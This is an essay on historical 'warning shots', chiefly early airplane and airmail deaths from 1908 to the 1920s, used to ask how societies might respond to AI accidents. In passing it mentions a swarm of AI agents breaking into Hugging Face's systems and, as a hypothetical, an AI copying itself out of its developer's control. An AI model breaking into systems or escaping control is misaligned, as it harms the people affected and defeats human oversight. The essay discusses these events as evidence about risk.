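# Warning shots in the history of technology: early airplane crashes, similar cases, and what they suggest about AI

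## What a warning shot is and how to judge the response

Literally, a warning shot is one that a guard or a warship fires to miss. Writers on risky technologies use the phrase for an event that shows a technology's danger while there is still time to prevent greater harm. The history of technology has many possible examples. In the United States, boilers burst on steamboats, early airplanes broke up or fell, and cars killed people for decades before Congress passed effective safety laws. Often the people with the power to prevent such deaths considered them acceptable because the machines did a great deal of good. But a few accidents led to changes in the law within about a year.

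*Warning shots*, a summer 2026 essay in the newsletter The Real AI, reports that many people assume governments will not act on large-scale AI risk until a rogue AI does serious damage. Many have told its author that they hope for such an accident. Whether that hope makes sense depends partly on how societies responded to earlier warnings. Comparing those cases requires some agreement on terms and on what counts as a response.

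### Warning shots, near misses, precursors and focusing events

Writers disagree about how much harm a warning shot involves. The strictest definition comes from *Warning shot*, a reference entry on the EA Forum, the discussion site of the effective altruism movement. It defines a warning shot as a global catastrophe that makes people more worried about future catastrophes and so lowers existential risk, the risk of human extinction or some equally permanent ruin. AI Impacts' *Examples of Warning Signs* (2023), a collection of historical cases by a group that researches the future of AI, notes that this definition excludes any event without large-scale harm. No airplane crash could qualify, and even the Chernobyl nuclear accident, which AI Impacts grades as catastrophic locally and significant regionally, probably would not.

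A passage in *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry* defines a warning shot the opposite way, as an occasion when nothing bad happened. If soldiers at a checkpoint fire on a car and kill the people inside, nobody calls that a warning shot. Most usage falls somewhere between the two. *Warning shots for AI existential risk*, another essay from the summer of 2026, applies the phrase to events that often do harm but need not, and its candidates range from an AI-caused pandemic to an AI system caught copying itself out of its developer's control. The Real AI essay uses the phrase both for something like Chernobyl and for "less harmful warning shots". AI Impacts lists several related terms ("fire alarm", "trigger event", "Sputnik moment") and notes that people use them inconsistently.

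Under the definition at the top of this section, an event can be a warning shot whether or not it caused harm and, more importantly, whether or not anybody listened. If only events that raised concern counted, an ignored warning shot would be a contradiction in terms, and we couldn't ask how often societies ignore them. The checkpoint passage contains the fair objection that calling something a "warning shot" is always a conclusion rather than an observation, since what one person calls a warning, another may call a minor bug with an easy patch. For old technologies, later events settle much of that dispute, as when more boilers burst. For a recent accident, the label is still a judgment, and people who agree on all the facts can disagree about it.

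A near miss is an event that could have caused serious harm but did not, often by luck. *A Note on Definitions* (National Academy of Engineering, 2004) describes it as a nearly complete chain of events that one more event would have turned into an accident. *The Accident Precursors Project* (National Academy of Engineering, 2004) gives an example from 1974. A United Airlines crew misunderstood its approach instructions and narrowly missed a mountain on the way into Dulles Airport, near Washington. The crew reported the mistake, and United alerted all its pilots, but no channel existed to carry the alert to other airlines. Six weeks later, the crew of TWA Flight 514 made a similar mistake in bad weather, descended too early and flew into the same mountain, killing everyone on board.

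The United flight was also a precursor, meaning an earlier failure with the same cause as a later disaster. Engineers often use the word more broadly. The academy's committee counted all the conditions, events and sequences that lead up to accidents as precursors, whereas the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps the term for events above a set level of severity. The narrower historical sense applies only in hindsight, so on the day the United crew landed, their flight was only a near miss.

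Precursors can also recur so often that people stop seeing them as warnings. Before the space shuttle Columbia broke up in 2003, insulating foam had repeatedly come loose and struck shuttles. According to the academy's report, this happened on 65 of the 79 missions for which there was photographic imagery. NASA's engineers and managers gradually came to see the strikes as ordinary. The sociologist Diane Vaughan calls this the normalization of deviance, in which an organization comes to treat a known departure from its own safety standard as normal.

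A focusing event is a sudden, visible event that draws public and official attention to a problem. *During Disaster* (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021) traces the term to the political scientist John Kingdon, who coined it in 1984, and to Thomas Birkland, who defined it more precisely in 1997. Birkland's definition covers sudden, fairly rare events that do harm or show that harm is possible, that concern a particular place or community, and that the public and policymakers learn about at almost the same time. He calls them *potential* focusing events because nobody can tell beforehand how much attention an event will get, and many disasters never produce the mobilization needed to change what a government works on.

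The attention an event gets doesn't always match its value as a warning. The United near miss was an excellent warning, but hardly anyone outside the company heard about it. Mad cow disease got enormous attention in Europe in the 1990s, and AI Impacts lists it among the events that helped turn Europeans against genetically modified crops, although cattle caught the disease from feed made of meat and bone, not from modified crops. AI Impacts rates the disease's relevance to those crops as low, and gives the same rating to the cloning of Dolly the sheep, which harmed nobody.

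### Warnings of the same harm and warnings of a larger one

A warning is *direct* when the event is a small instance of the feared harm. For example, when a steamboat's boiler bursts, people fear that more boilers will burst. Because the accident is an instance of that harm, anyone can count the deaths, compare them with the number of boats in service, and check some years later whether a new rule reduced them. A direct warning can also come without an accident. In 1985 scientists reported that the ozone layer over Antarctica was thinning, a limited instance of the damage that chlorofluorocarbons, a family of industrial chemicals, could do elsewhere. Two years later, governments agreed on a treaty to phase the chemicals out.

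An *indirect* warning is an accident that people take as evidence of a larger harm of another kind. Much of the AI debate concerns such warnings. In July 2026 a swarm of OpenAI's AI agents (AI systems that use software tools to carry out many steps, with little or no human direction at each one) broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *The swarm has made me feel AI risk in my bones*, a personal account on the EA Forum, describes how this event made the danger feel real to a writer who had read arguments about AI and extinction for years without quite believing them. But a break-in is a different kind of harm from extinction, and getting from one to the other takes several steps of argument. A reader who rejects any of those steps can accept that the break-in happened and remain unworried about extinction. Because the writer already knew the argument well, the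 account is also weak evidence of how the general public would interpret the same event.

The psychologist Paul Slovic uses the term "signal value" for what people think an accident indicates about the likelihood of similar or more destructive mishaps in future. In his view, signal value determines, more than anything else, how serious the accident seems and what it costs the company or industry in the long run. His examples of high-signal events are the Bhopal chemical disaster, Chernobyl and the loss of the shuttle Challenger. A direct warning is mainly evidence about similar mishaps, while an indirect warning matters only if people believe it is evidence about more destructive ones.

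*Will there be warning shots?*, from the online companion to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that an AI disaster humanity survives would almost necessarily come from a system much less intelligent than the ones its writers fear, so people may well learn some other lesson from it. If a terrorist used AI to make a biological weapon, for example, AI companies could answer that the real danger was AI in the wrong hands, and that they must now hurry to build a better AI to defend against pandemics. The writers are certain that superintelligence would be fatal. Many readers are not, but on either view the accident would differ from the feared harm. Indirect warnings can still be useful. A break-in can show that a containment method failed, and developers may be relying on the same method for the next, more capable system. How much an indirect warning proves depends on how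 much the two situations share, which has to be argued case by case.

### Questions for each case

AI Impacts grades its examples by the harm they did and by their relevance to the problem that activists cared about, and it notes the policies that followed without grading them. To judge the response as well, one has to ask:

- What happened, and how many people died?
- Who knew the cause, and when?
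- What reasons did people give for carrying on?
- Who acted: makers, buyers, insurers or legislators?
- How long did it take to get a binding rule, meaning a law or order that a government can enforce with penalties?
- Did the rule work?

The second question is partly about attribution, meaning agreement on what caused an accident and who or what was responsible. A single engineer may know the cause for years before others agree on it.

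How fast a response was depends on when you start counting. Congress passed the Oil Pollution Act in 1990, the year after the tanker Exxon Valdez spilled its oil in Alaska. DeLeo and colleagues point out that the spill broke a long legislative deadlock. The response looks quick measured from the spill, but slow measured from the start of that deadlock. It is useful to know both the time since the first known warning and the time since the accident that finally led people to act.

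It is harder to tell whether a rule worked than whether it passed. Deaths per unit of use are a better measure than total deaths, because a new technology usually spreads while it improves, and total deaths can rise even as each trip or machine becomes safer. A new law also doesn't prove that anybody learned anything. According to DeLeo and colleagues, many laws passed after disasters do little more than send extra money to existing programs, without looking closely at whether those programs work. The scale below therefore has two grades for laws.

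| Grade | What people did |
|---|---|
| None | Makers and officials carried on as before |
| Private repair | A maker or operator fixed its own product or practice; nobody else had to |
| Voluntary standard | An industry or professional body agreed on a common practice that firms remain free to ignore |
| Weak law | Legislators or regulators made a binding rule, but it missed the cause, lacked enforcement or left the harm much as it was |
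| Effective law | Officials enforced a binding rule, and harm from that cause fell in a way that the rule plausibly explains |

United's 1974 alert to its pilots was a sensible response, but it was limited to one airline and did nothing to protect the passengers on the TWA flight.

An invented case illustrates the grades. In January of year 1, a gas heater catches fire and kills two people. The maker's engineer finds that a brass fitting cracks in cold weather. The company changes the fitting in new heaters but leaves 40,000 old ones in people's homes, arguing that coal stoves kill far more people and poor families need the heat. This response is a private repair, defended with an acceptable-cost argument. In year 3, another maker's heater with the same fitting kills five people. The trade association responds with a voluntary standard for fittings, which half the makers follow. In January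 of year 6, a hotel fire kills 31 people and gets wide newspaper coverage. In September, the legislature passes a weak law that bans the brass fitting but hires no inspectors, and about four people a year continue to die. In year 9, the legislature pays for inspectors and orders a recall. The response earns the top grade only when the deaths stop within the next two years, even though more households own heaters than ever.

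The first fire was a direct warning and turned out to be a precursor. The hotel fire was the focusing event. The first binding rule took eight months counting from the hotel fire, or five years and eight months counting from the first deaths. The case's grade also depends on the year in which it is judged, and any grade for an accident as recent as the Hugging Face break-in has to be provisional.

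The scale measures how strong a response was, not how wise. A strong law can answer the wrong danger, and a voluntary standard that every firm follows may save more lives than a statute. Nor do more deaths reliably bring a higher grade. *Warning shots for AI existential risk* puts the excess deaths from COVID-19 at between 15 and 35 million and finds that societies have since done surprisingly little to prepare for the next pandemic. (Explanations for this sort of inaction, such as the policy window, a short period in which a recognized problem, a ready remedy and political will coincide, are a separate matter.)

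### Why a list of cases cannot show how often people ignore warnings

People remember an ignored warning if a disaster followed it and forget it otherwise. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that engineers receive 1,000 warnings and ignore 100 of them, and that ten of the ignored ones end in disaster. A historian who starts from the ten disasters will find an ignored warning behind each and may conclude that people always ignore warnings, when the engineers ignored only one warning in ten.

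The National Academy of Engineering's committee observes that investigations after a catastrophe commonly turn up missed signals and dismissed alerts, and it cautions against hindsight bias, the tendency to think after an accident that anyone watching should have seen it coming. Precursors are far more numerous than accidents, and they are ambiguous, because an event that nearly caused an accident is evidence both that the system is dangerous and that it withstood the event. Successful responses are also missing from the record. Elisabeth Paté-Cornell, a risk analyst who spoke at the committee's workshop, described precursors that people ignored before catastrophes and others that people recognized, after which disasters may have been avoided. Nobody can be sure they were, because nobody can observe a disaster that did not happen.

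The European Environment Agency ran into this problem with its well-known 2001 report, which told 14 stories of hazards, including asbestos, and was mostly about warnings that people heeded too late. According to edie's *Precautionary principle important for decision-makers, new research shows*, the agency asked contributors to judge decisions by the "spirit of the times" and not by hindsight. It also looked for false alarms but found none strong enough to include. The agency's *Late lessons II*, published in 2013, acknowledged this gap and tried to fill it. Researchers reviewed 88 alleged false alarms and confirmed only four: a US swine flu scare, saccharin, food irradiation and a corn blight.

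Finding only four false alarms among 88 cases is probably weak evidence that warnings are nearly always right. A critic writing for the Cambridge Network objects that the definition produced the result, since a false alarm counted only if a government had regulated and scientists had since become highly confident that the risk was low. The piece is hostile in tone, but this objection seems right, because the definition excluded alarms that officials ignored and that then came to nothing. Those cases are also missing from the history books. In addition, the 88 cases included only warnings that somebody had already called false alarms, so they don't represent warnings in general.

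A sounder method is to choose cases by type of event rather than by outcome. Birkland's *After Disaster* examines whole classes of event (earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents), including events that did not change policy. But these classes consist of disasters, so they leave out most near misses. A set of famous accidents can show how a response came about, who resisted it and how many years it took, but not how likely people are to ignore the next warning.

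## Airplane deaths, 1908 to 1914

Lieutenant Thomas Selfridge of the US Army was the first person to die in a powered airplane crash. On 17 September 1908 he was riding with Orville Wright over Fort Myer, Virginia. Wright was trying to show that his machine met the terms of a $25,000 contract with the Signal Corps, which ran the Army's communications and, by then, its aviation. He had just fitted longer propellers, about nine feet across instead of eight feet eight inches, to gain speed for an official trial.

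Lieutenant Frank Lahm saw the crash, helped pull Wright from the wreckage and then investigated the accident. In his report, the text of which Martin (1993) introduces in *The First United States Army*, Lahm said he believed that vibration had made the right propeller touch a wire that braced the rear rudder. Wright heard a clicking behind him, which Lahm took to be the blade tapping the wire. Then the blade struck hard enough to tear the wire from its socket, and two and a half feet of the blade broke off. The loose rudder fell to one side. As the machine glided down, air pushing on the rudder from beneath lifted the tail, until the airplane pitched forward and dropped the last 75 feet. Selfridge died that evening of a fractured skull. Wright spent about six weeks in the hospital with a broken thigh and broken ribs.

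A board of Signal Corps officers had examined the wreck and questioned witnesses the morning after the crash. They blamed "the accidental breaking of a propeller blade", without explaining why it broke. Lahm gave a fuller explanation five months later, but Wilbur Wright disagreed with it. According to the Flight Safety Foundation's *Propeller Failure Precipitated Wright Flyer Control Loss* (2003), Wilbur inspected the machine and concluded that one blade had first split along its length, flattened and stopped producing thrust. The imbalance then brought another blade into the wire. The brothers could make repairs without settling the disagreement. They made the blades heavier and stronger, which would help if blades were splitting. They also braced the propeller supports so that no blade could reach the wires, which would help whichever explanation was right.

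The Army kept the contract. Orville returned to Fort Myer in June 1909 and flew the endurance trial in July with Lahm as his passenger. The Signal Corps accepted the airplane on 2 August, less than eleven months after Selfridge's death. Martin sees the inquiry as the start of the military's flight safety program and says that it worked. That seems fair for this one cause of accidents. The fix was a private repair on the scale in the previous section, made by a manufacturer who had nearly died in his own machine and had a sale to complete.

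### How many people died

For almost a year after the Fort Myer crash, nobody else died in an airplane. Smithsonian magazine's *After Thomas Selfridge* identifies the second victim as Eugène Lefebvre, chief pilot of the French Wright company, who crashed in September 1909 while testing a machine for a customer. After that the deaths came faster. In an article quoted in The Saturday Evening Post's *A Pilot Reflects, Then Grounds Himself*, Frank Elser, a pilot who gave up flying in late 1911, counted 102 deaths in the United States and Europe since 1908. Sixty-four of them occurred in the first ten months of 1911, or about one every five days, compared with 38 in the 27 months before.

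Dave Lam's *Aircraft Deaths* (2010) is a much longer list, with more than 1,000 names up to August 1914. Subtracting Elser's total from Lam's would not give the deaths of the next three years, because Lam covers the whole world and includes passengers, people on the ground and, where he could, airmen who died in the Balkan Wars. He also warns that he has probably missed many deaths outside Europe and North America.

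His list also repeats errors from the newspapers of the time. It includes a Walter Archer, supposedly killed in Colorado in December 1910, with a note that two magazines of the day reported that no such man existed. It lists both Eustace Berne and Eustace Byrne as struck by a propeller at Eastchurch in England on 21 April 1913, but they are surely one person. Walter Brookins, a Wright pilot whose death newspapers reported more than once, appears with a question mark, though he lived until 1953. So "about a thousand" is a reasonable description of the list, but it is not an exact death toll.

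Neither Elser nor Lam gives the number of flights or hours flown, so their totals can't show whether flying was becoming more or less dangerous. The best figures for a death rate come from the US Army, which knew how many officers it had. According to the Air Force Historical Studies Office's *The United States Army Air Arm* (1985), the Army had assigned 48 officers to aviation by the end of February 1914, and 12 of them, or one in four, had died in crashes. Another 18 had left aviation duty, so the risk to anyone who stayed was higher than that.

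Army flying also became more dangerous at the end of the period. In August 1913 the Army had 16 pilots and 8 students. Over the next six months, five officers died. New students also arrived, so the risk was somewhat lower than five in 24, but few soldiers in peacetime faced a risk close to that.

Exhibition pilots may have died at a higher rate than Army pilots. Smithsonian magazine's *Ladies and Gentlemen, The Aeroplane!* follows seven pilots who flew for the Wrights' exhibition team from 1910. Four had died in crashes by the middle of June 1912, two while working for the team and two after leaving it. Lam mentions reported death rates as high as 87 percent in some groups of early aviators, but he doesn't identify the groups and says the overall rate was much lower. Seven pilots is a tiny sample, and their stunts were unusually dangerous. The Army figure is a better guide to the risk for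 trained men doing more ordinary flying, though it measures deaths per officer, not per flight.

### Why flying went on

The Wrights formed their exhibition team because a rival, Glenn Curtiss, was winning prizes, and because shows looked like the most practical way to earn money from airplanes. The company paid its pilots $20 a week plus $50 for each day they flew, and kept the prize money. The pilots had to pay for their own injuries. By the end of August 1910, Wilbur reported $186,000 in receipts, contracts and guarantees, more than seven times the price of the Army's airplane.

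Ralph Johnstone died in Denver that November. Another pilot saw the wings of Johnstone's plane twist out of shape during a steep spiral. Arch Hoxsey died in Los Angeles six weeks later. Katharine Wright, the brothers' sister, wrote that she was sick of the exhibition business and that it was "so absolutely wrong". The company set up annuities for Johnstone's widow and Hoxsey's mother, and the team kept flying. In June 1911 Orville reported receipts of $22,540 and expenses of $19,400 for the year so far, not counting wear on the machines. Wilbur answered that only big profits could make up for the worry, and that without them he wanted to get out as soon as possible. The brothers disbanded the team in November.

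This is a very clear case of people treating deaths as acceptable. The deaths distressed the Wrights, and Wilbur went to Johnstone's funeral. But the brothers kept the business going for most of a year after Hoxsey's death, and when Wilbur explained why they might stop, he judged the business by whether it made enough money.

The crowds wanted danger, and the Wrights could do little about it. Wilbur had told Hoxsey and Johnstone that he would count anything beyond plain flying as a fault, but plain flying soon bored people who had already seen an airplane. Elser wrote that spectators became more demanding every day, and that one crowd jeered at the pilot J. J. Frisbie until he took off in a treacherous wind and was killed. Newspapers reported that spectators in Denver swarmed over Johnstone's body for souvenirs and stole his gloves.

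Elser writes that many pilots had been fatalists who believed that a man dies when his time comes. He thought this fatalism was fading by late 1911, mainly because of the death of Eugene Ely at Macon, Georgia. Ely was known for his caution. When Lincoln Beachey, another well-known pilot, proposed flying a complete loop, Ely told him to try it himself. Ely died in a short dip of a kind he had made hundreds of times. Most of the pilots killed before him had been daredevils, so a careful pilot could believe that caution would protect him, and Ely's death made that harder to believe.

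Some pilots, including Elser, took the warning and quit. Spencer Crane, a mechanic training for the Wright team, quit after Brookins flew him under telephone wires that they were too low to clear. Crane went home that night and sent Orville a telegram calling the work "needless risk". But others were eager to replace them. As soon as newspapers reported Ely's death, many people applied to his employer, and most of them had never been near an airplane. Elser called the newcomers people "whose nerve is ignorance", though he had a reason to put it strongly because he was defending his own decision to stop. Still, if beginners replaced experienced pilots, quitting was sensible for each person who did it but did nothing to make flying safer.

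It also helped that people could often blame the pilot, because then nobody had to change the airplane. Reports of Lefebvre's death mentioned his recklessness and a $4 fine for dangerous flying at Reims. Antonio Fernández, a tailor from Nice who died in December 1909, was fairly blamed, since he had ignored his mechanic and tied up a defective part with twine. In other cases the blame was a guess. Elser quoted one authority who thought Johnstone had been attempting a loop, but Wilbur compared conflicting accounts and never reached a firm explanation.

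Governments also carried on with aviation because other governments were doing so. In March 1912, after repeated warnings that the United States was spending far less on aviation than other powers, the House of Representatives asked the Secretary of War for a review of progress abroad. In France, an airplane flown by a man named Train had killed the minister of war, Maurice Berteaux, on 21 May 1911 as he stood among the spectators at Issy-les-Moulineaux, near Paris. Berteaux was a bystander, whereas most of the dead had chosen to fly, and people generally tolerate a risk more easily when the victims chose it. Even so, his death did not turn France against military flying. French military aircraft were operating in Algeria by February 1912, and the army reorganized its air service into three groups that March.

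### The groundings and accident reports of 1912

In 1912 two governments responded to the crashes by stopping pilots from flying whole classes of airplane, and a private club began publishing the causes of accidents.

The French case involved the Blériot, a monoplane (an airplane with one pair of wings). On 4 January 1910, Léon Delagrange, one of the best-known pilots in Europe, was turning at Bordeaux when the left wing of his Blériot broke and the right one immediately collapsed. Hubert Le Blon died in a Blériot on 2 April after the same kind of failure. According to Smithsonian magazine, the company took another two years to change the wing. The RAF Museum's *World Aviation in 1912* records that the French government grounded Blériot monoplanes in March 1912 because of structural failures. Louis Blériot investigated, and the government lifted the ban after two weeks.

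Delagrange's crash was a warning shot and, once Le Blon had died in the same way, a precursor. The contrast in timing suggests that the delay was not mainly technical. Blériot satisfied the government within two weeks once he risked losing an important customer, so he could probably have found the weakness sooner. However, two more years of accidents may have made the cause easier to see.

In Britain the Royal Aero Club, a private body that organized flying as a sport, set up a committee on public safety and accidents in February 1912. Its first published report covered the crash of a Flanders monoplane at Brooklands, in Surrey, on 13 May. The airplane had been flying with its tail low. It slipped sideways in a turn, stalled (its wings lost their lift) and fell about 200 feet, killing the pilot and his passenger. The committee blamed the pilot. It finished the investigation within about three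 weeks, and the magazine *Flight* printed the report on 8 June. The report presented facts, then analysis, conclusions and recommendations, an order that accident investigators still use.

*The Father of Crash Investigation*, in Smithsonian magazine, calls Lahm's 1909 report the first airplane accident report. Both claims can be right, because Lahm wrote for his superiors in the War Department and the Royal Aero Club wrote for anyone who flew. That difference matters more than who came first. In 1974 United Airlines had no channel for telling other airlines about its near miss, while the Royal Aero Club had already used a weekly magazine for this purpose in 1912. But the club could only advise manufacturers, and had no power to make them alter an airplane.

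The British War Office could decide what its own pilots flew, and in September 1912 it banned them from flying monoplanes. Concern about monoplanes had grown that year after one broke up in the air over Richmond, killing its pilot, Graham Gilmour. On 10 September, two airmen of the new Royal Flying Corps died when their Bristol monoplane crashed at Wolvercote, near Oxford. The RAF Museum's *British Military Aviation in 1912* dates the ban to 12 September, while Hansard (1913), the official record of debates in Parliament, refers to an order of 14 September.

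A government committee investigated the monoplane accidents and recommended alterations to the machines. Colonel Seely, the Secretary for War, told Parliament that an order issued on 8 May 1913 had allowed monoplanes again, after a ban of almost eight months. In July a member of Parliament named Sandys asked whether every monoplane had been altered and how many had flown since the ban ended. Seely deferred his answer to a general statement two days later. Sandys was asking the right questions, because a ban removes a danger only while it lasts, and safety afterwards depends on whether the repairs are made.

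### The Wright Model C

The US Army had its worst run of crashes with the Wright Model C, a two-seat scout with a more powerful engine than the earlier Model B. The first one crashed on 11 June 1912 during a climbing test that the Army required before accepting it, killing Al Welsh, formerly of the exhibition team, and Lieutenant Leighton Hazelhurst. An Army board blamed Welsh, who had deliberately dived at about 45 degrees to gain speed. One witness's account suggested that the elevator, which raises and lowers the nose, might not have responded when Welsh tried to pull up. The Army continued to take deliveries of the Model C after the crash.

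Between July 1913 and February 1914 six more Model Cs crashed. Published counts of the crashes and deaths differ, mostly because writers included different machines. The Air Force Historical Studies Office says that the government bought six Model Cs, that five of them killed six men, and that Lahm survived when the other plunged into Manila Bay. The six dead were Lieutenants Loren Call, Moss Love, Perry Rich, Eric Ellington, Hugh Kelly and Henry Post. Including Welsh and Hazelhurst brings the total to eight, but the official history leaves them out because the Army had not yet accepted their airplane.

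The same history mentions two Model Cs still at the Army's flying school in San Diego in February 1914, when all six should have been gone. Both were hybrids, one an older Burgess airplane rebuilt to the Model C design and the other a Model C with the weaker Model B engine. Counting them gives eight machines in service, of which six crashed. A caption in the *Jeff Huston Collection* (2026), a set of aircraft photographs, reports that four of six crashed and three pilots died, which can't be right given the names above.

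Orville Wright maintained that the airplane was sound and that the pilots had not learned to handle its power. He thought they applied full power in level flight, which raised the wings to such a steep angle that they stalled. He proposed that pilots use full power only to climb, and he invented an instrument to warn them when a climb or dive became too steep. His chief instructor blamed poor maintenance, but Grover Loening, who managed the Wright Company's factory, concluded that the design was defective.

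The crashes fit Loening's view better. Love was gliding down on 4 September 1913 when, at about 300 feet, he apparently added power, and the airplane went straight into the ground. On 24 November, Ellington and his student Kelly were gliding toward their hangar with a misfiring engine when the glide suddenly steepened into a dive. The accident report attributed the crash to the type's inherent tendency to plunge when its power rose suddenly during a glide. On 9 February 1914, Post descended safely from about 12,000 feet to 1,000, but then the nose dropped further and further until he hit San Diego Bay. The investigating officers could not determine the cause, but they did not think he was at fault. The Air Force Historical Studies Office concludes that the elevator was too weak and became more likely to fail as the airplane went faster.

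Captain Arthur Cowan, who commanded the school, argued that these pilots were among the Army's best, so something was probably wrong with the airplane. Orville may have been right about some of the crashes, and the misfiring engine gives the maintenance theory some support. But even if better training could have prevented every crash, an airplane that had killed Ellington, the school's chief instructor, was a poor choice for teaching students.

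By then the pilots no longer wanted to fly these machines. On 16 February 1914, a week after Post's death, the Chief Signal Officer ordered the Army to stop using the Model B and Model C. He also appointed a board of five pilots, which recommended flying only tractors, airplanes with the propeller in front. This in effect ruled out every pusher, the older type with the propeller behind the wings. The Army took its seven remaining pushers out of commission on 24 February, including those built by Curtiss. (*1912-1913 Wright Model C*, a page on a Wright brothers history site, puts the ban in late 1914, but the Army's own dates are more specific and therefore preferable.) The Army also hired Loening as an engineer to review the safety of its airplanes.

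The decision slowed training because few officers could fly tractors. The crew of a tractor also had a worse view of the ground, a serious drawback in an airplane meant for scouting. The ban was not complete, since one of the seven condemned machines was apparently still flying that summer.

The crashes led the Inspector General's Department to inspect the Army's school for the first time that February. Colonel J. L. Chamberlain wrote a very unfavorable report that criticized the manufacturers most harshly, especially the Wright Company. General George Scriven, the Chief Signal Officer, who had just grounded the Wright machines, disagreed, arguing that despite the accidents, the results were "fully commensurate with the means provided" for establishing a new art.

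The Army also passed up at least one safety device. On 23 February 1914, two weeks after Post's death, the manufacturer Glenn Martin took the parachutist Charles Broadwick up over San Diego. Broadwick jumped from 1,150 feet with a pack that opened automatically, and it worked perfectly. After further tests, officers recommended buying some of the packs and the Army set aside money for them, but there is no record of a purchase. Army pilots did not get parachutes as regular equipment until after the First World War.

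### Who acted and who did not

The US Army grounded the Model C one week after the last deadly crash and 20 months after the first. France grounded the Blériots 26 months after the wings of Delagrange's plane failed. The War Office acted within a few days of the Wolvercote accident, but that accident was the last in a series. In each case officials acted after several deaths, when it had become difficult to blame them all on separate mistakes.

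Those who did act were mostly military buyers, who had good reasons to. In a crash, an army lost an expensive machine and often a trained officer, and it could investigate the wreck, compare it with earlier ones and refuse to buy more of the same machine. A promoter at a county fair had much weaker reasons to act, because he hired his pilots by the day and could find others. The Royal Aero Club also acted, through publicity. The British and American groundings applied only to military pilots, so a civilian could go on flying a machine that his country's army had just condemned. On the previous section's scale, the groundings count as private repairs by unusually large operators. Nobody knows whether they reduced deaths per flight, for the same reason that nobody can calculate the earlier rate.

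Congress did much less. According to the Air Force Historical Studies Office, bills of 1908, 1909 and 1910 to give the Signal Corps more men never reached the floor of either house. In August 1912 the House passed Representative Thomas Hardwick's bill to double flyers' pay, with an amendment delaying its effect by five years, but the Senate never passed it. (The RAF Museum's chronology lists the bill as passed, but the museum apparently mistook the House vote for a law.) In March 1913 Congress gave Army flyers 35 percent extra pay. A bill to provide for the families of flyers who died did not pass.

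Extra pay compensated officers for the danger but did not reduce it, and that August the Chief Signal Officer used the pay to recruit more volunteers. None of the bills in the official history set a standard for building or inspecting airplanes, though the War Department had been asking Congress for officers, money and higher pay. In March 1915 Congress authorized a National Advisory Committee for Aeronautics, which could study and advise but could not order manufacturers to change anything. Congress did not pass a general safety law for civilian flying until the Air Commerce Act of 1926.

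## How the United States came to regulate flying, 1918 to 1938

For eight years before Congress passed the Air Commerce Act, the federal government itself ran a dangerous airmail service. On 15 May 1918 the Post Office Department began carrying mail by airplane between Washington and New York. Army pilots flew the planes at first, and in August the department hired civilians. By September 1920 the route reached San Francisco. The pilots sat in open cockpits and navigated by rivers and railroads. One of them later put the chance of engine failure on any flight at fifty-fifty.

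### Deaths in the air mail service

According to Smithsonian magazine's *Delivering the Mail Was Once One of the Riskiest Jobs in America*, 32 of the roughly 230 men who flew for the Post Office between 1918 and 1927 died in crashes, or about one in seven. The Postal Service's historian, in *Airmail History in Pictures, 1918–1928*, counts 34 of about 200, or about one in six. The two counts differ more over how many men flew than over how many died. Air Mail Pioneers' *Fatalities in the Line of Duty* also lists 34 pilots among the 43 people it names. Most of the other nine were mechanics and helpers, two of whom died when a propeller hit them.

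The magazine also reports that six pilots died in the first week, which can't be right. The first name on the roll is Carl Smith, who died on 16 December 1918, seven months after the service began. The Army pilots who flew before August had no fatal crashes. The writer may have been thinking of 1934, when the Army took over the mail again and six airmen were dead by the end of the first week.

The worst year was 1920, with 15 deaths. On 1 September an airplane of a type labeled JL caught fire in the air, killing the mechanic and the pilot, Max Miller, who had made the first civilian mail flight. Thirteen days later another JL caught fire. Its pilot landed safely, but a tank exploded before he and his mechanic could get out. Three more men died in a third JL the following February, from an unknown cause. If both fires started the same way, the first was a precursor that left less than two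 weeks to prevent the second.

Congress did threaten to stop funding the air mail in early 1921, but because it was inefficient. Without lights, pilots could fly the mail only by day and had to hand it over to trains at night. Otto Praeger, the postal official in charge, arranged a demonstration of continuous flying across the country on 22 February. William Lewis stalled on takeoff in Nevada and died. Snow stopped the two westbound flights. That left Jack Knight, who had broken his nose in a crash a few days earlier. He flew through the night and a snowstorm to Iowa City, where workers had lit barrels of gasoline to mark the field, and then on to Chicago. Despite Lewis's death, the demonstration persuaded Congress, which soon voted to keep funding the air mail.

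Nancy Pope, a curator at the National Postal Museum, told the magazine that the pilots "understood the bargain they had made", risking their lives because businesses, banks and the government depended on the mail. Hundreds of people, many of whom had never flown, applied to join them. As with exhibition flying before the war, there were enough volunteers for the service to keep going when it lost pilots.

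The air mail service nevertheless became much safer without a safety law. The Post Office set up flashing beacons, visible for up to nine miles, every three miles between Chicago and Cheyenne, and lit the landing fields with floodlights. Regular night flying began on 1 July 1924. In 1926 the service introduced Douglas airplanes, which were faster and had a longer range. According to USPS, crews found and corrected weaknesses in the machines by trial and error throughout these years.

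The beacons probably get too much of the credit. The roll lists nine deaths in 1921 and only one in 1922, before the lighted airway existed. It lists six in 1923, three in 1924, and then one a year until the service ended. Most of the improvement therefore came before the lights, presumably from better maintenance and more experienced pilots. The lights then allowed night flying without a return to the losses of 1920. The last two years also look safer than they were, because private contractors began taking over the routes in February 1926 and the roll leaves out their deaths. None of these sources gives the miles flown, so a proper death rate can't be calculated. On the five-grade scale, this was a private repair by a very large operator.

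### Traveling fliers and the bills that failed

Outside the mail service, anyone could fly any airplane. After the war the government sold thousands of surplus airplanes cheaply, and pilots toured the country in them, performing stunts and selling rides. TIME's *Dangerous Gypsies* gives figures for 1922 from the Aeronautical Chamber of Commerce, the industry's trade association. About 1,200 civilian airplanes were flying, half of them for established companies. Those companies had 12 accidents, which injured seven people, while the traveling pilots, whom the Chamber called "gypsies", had 122, which injured 100.

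The Chamber stood to gain from this comparison, since the traveling pilots gave its members a bad name and competed with them for customers. The comparison also leaves out how many hours each group flew. But the two groups had about the same number of airplanes, and a tenfold difference in accidents is too large to be explained by biased counting alone. The Chamber blamed the accidents on poor equipment, lack of inspection, bad piloting and stunts, and asked Congress for a law, which the magazine said had been "long urged and indefinitely delayed".

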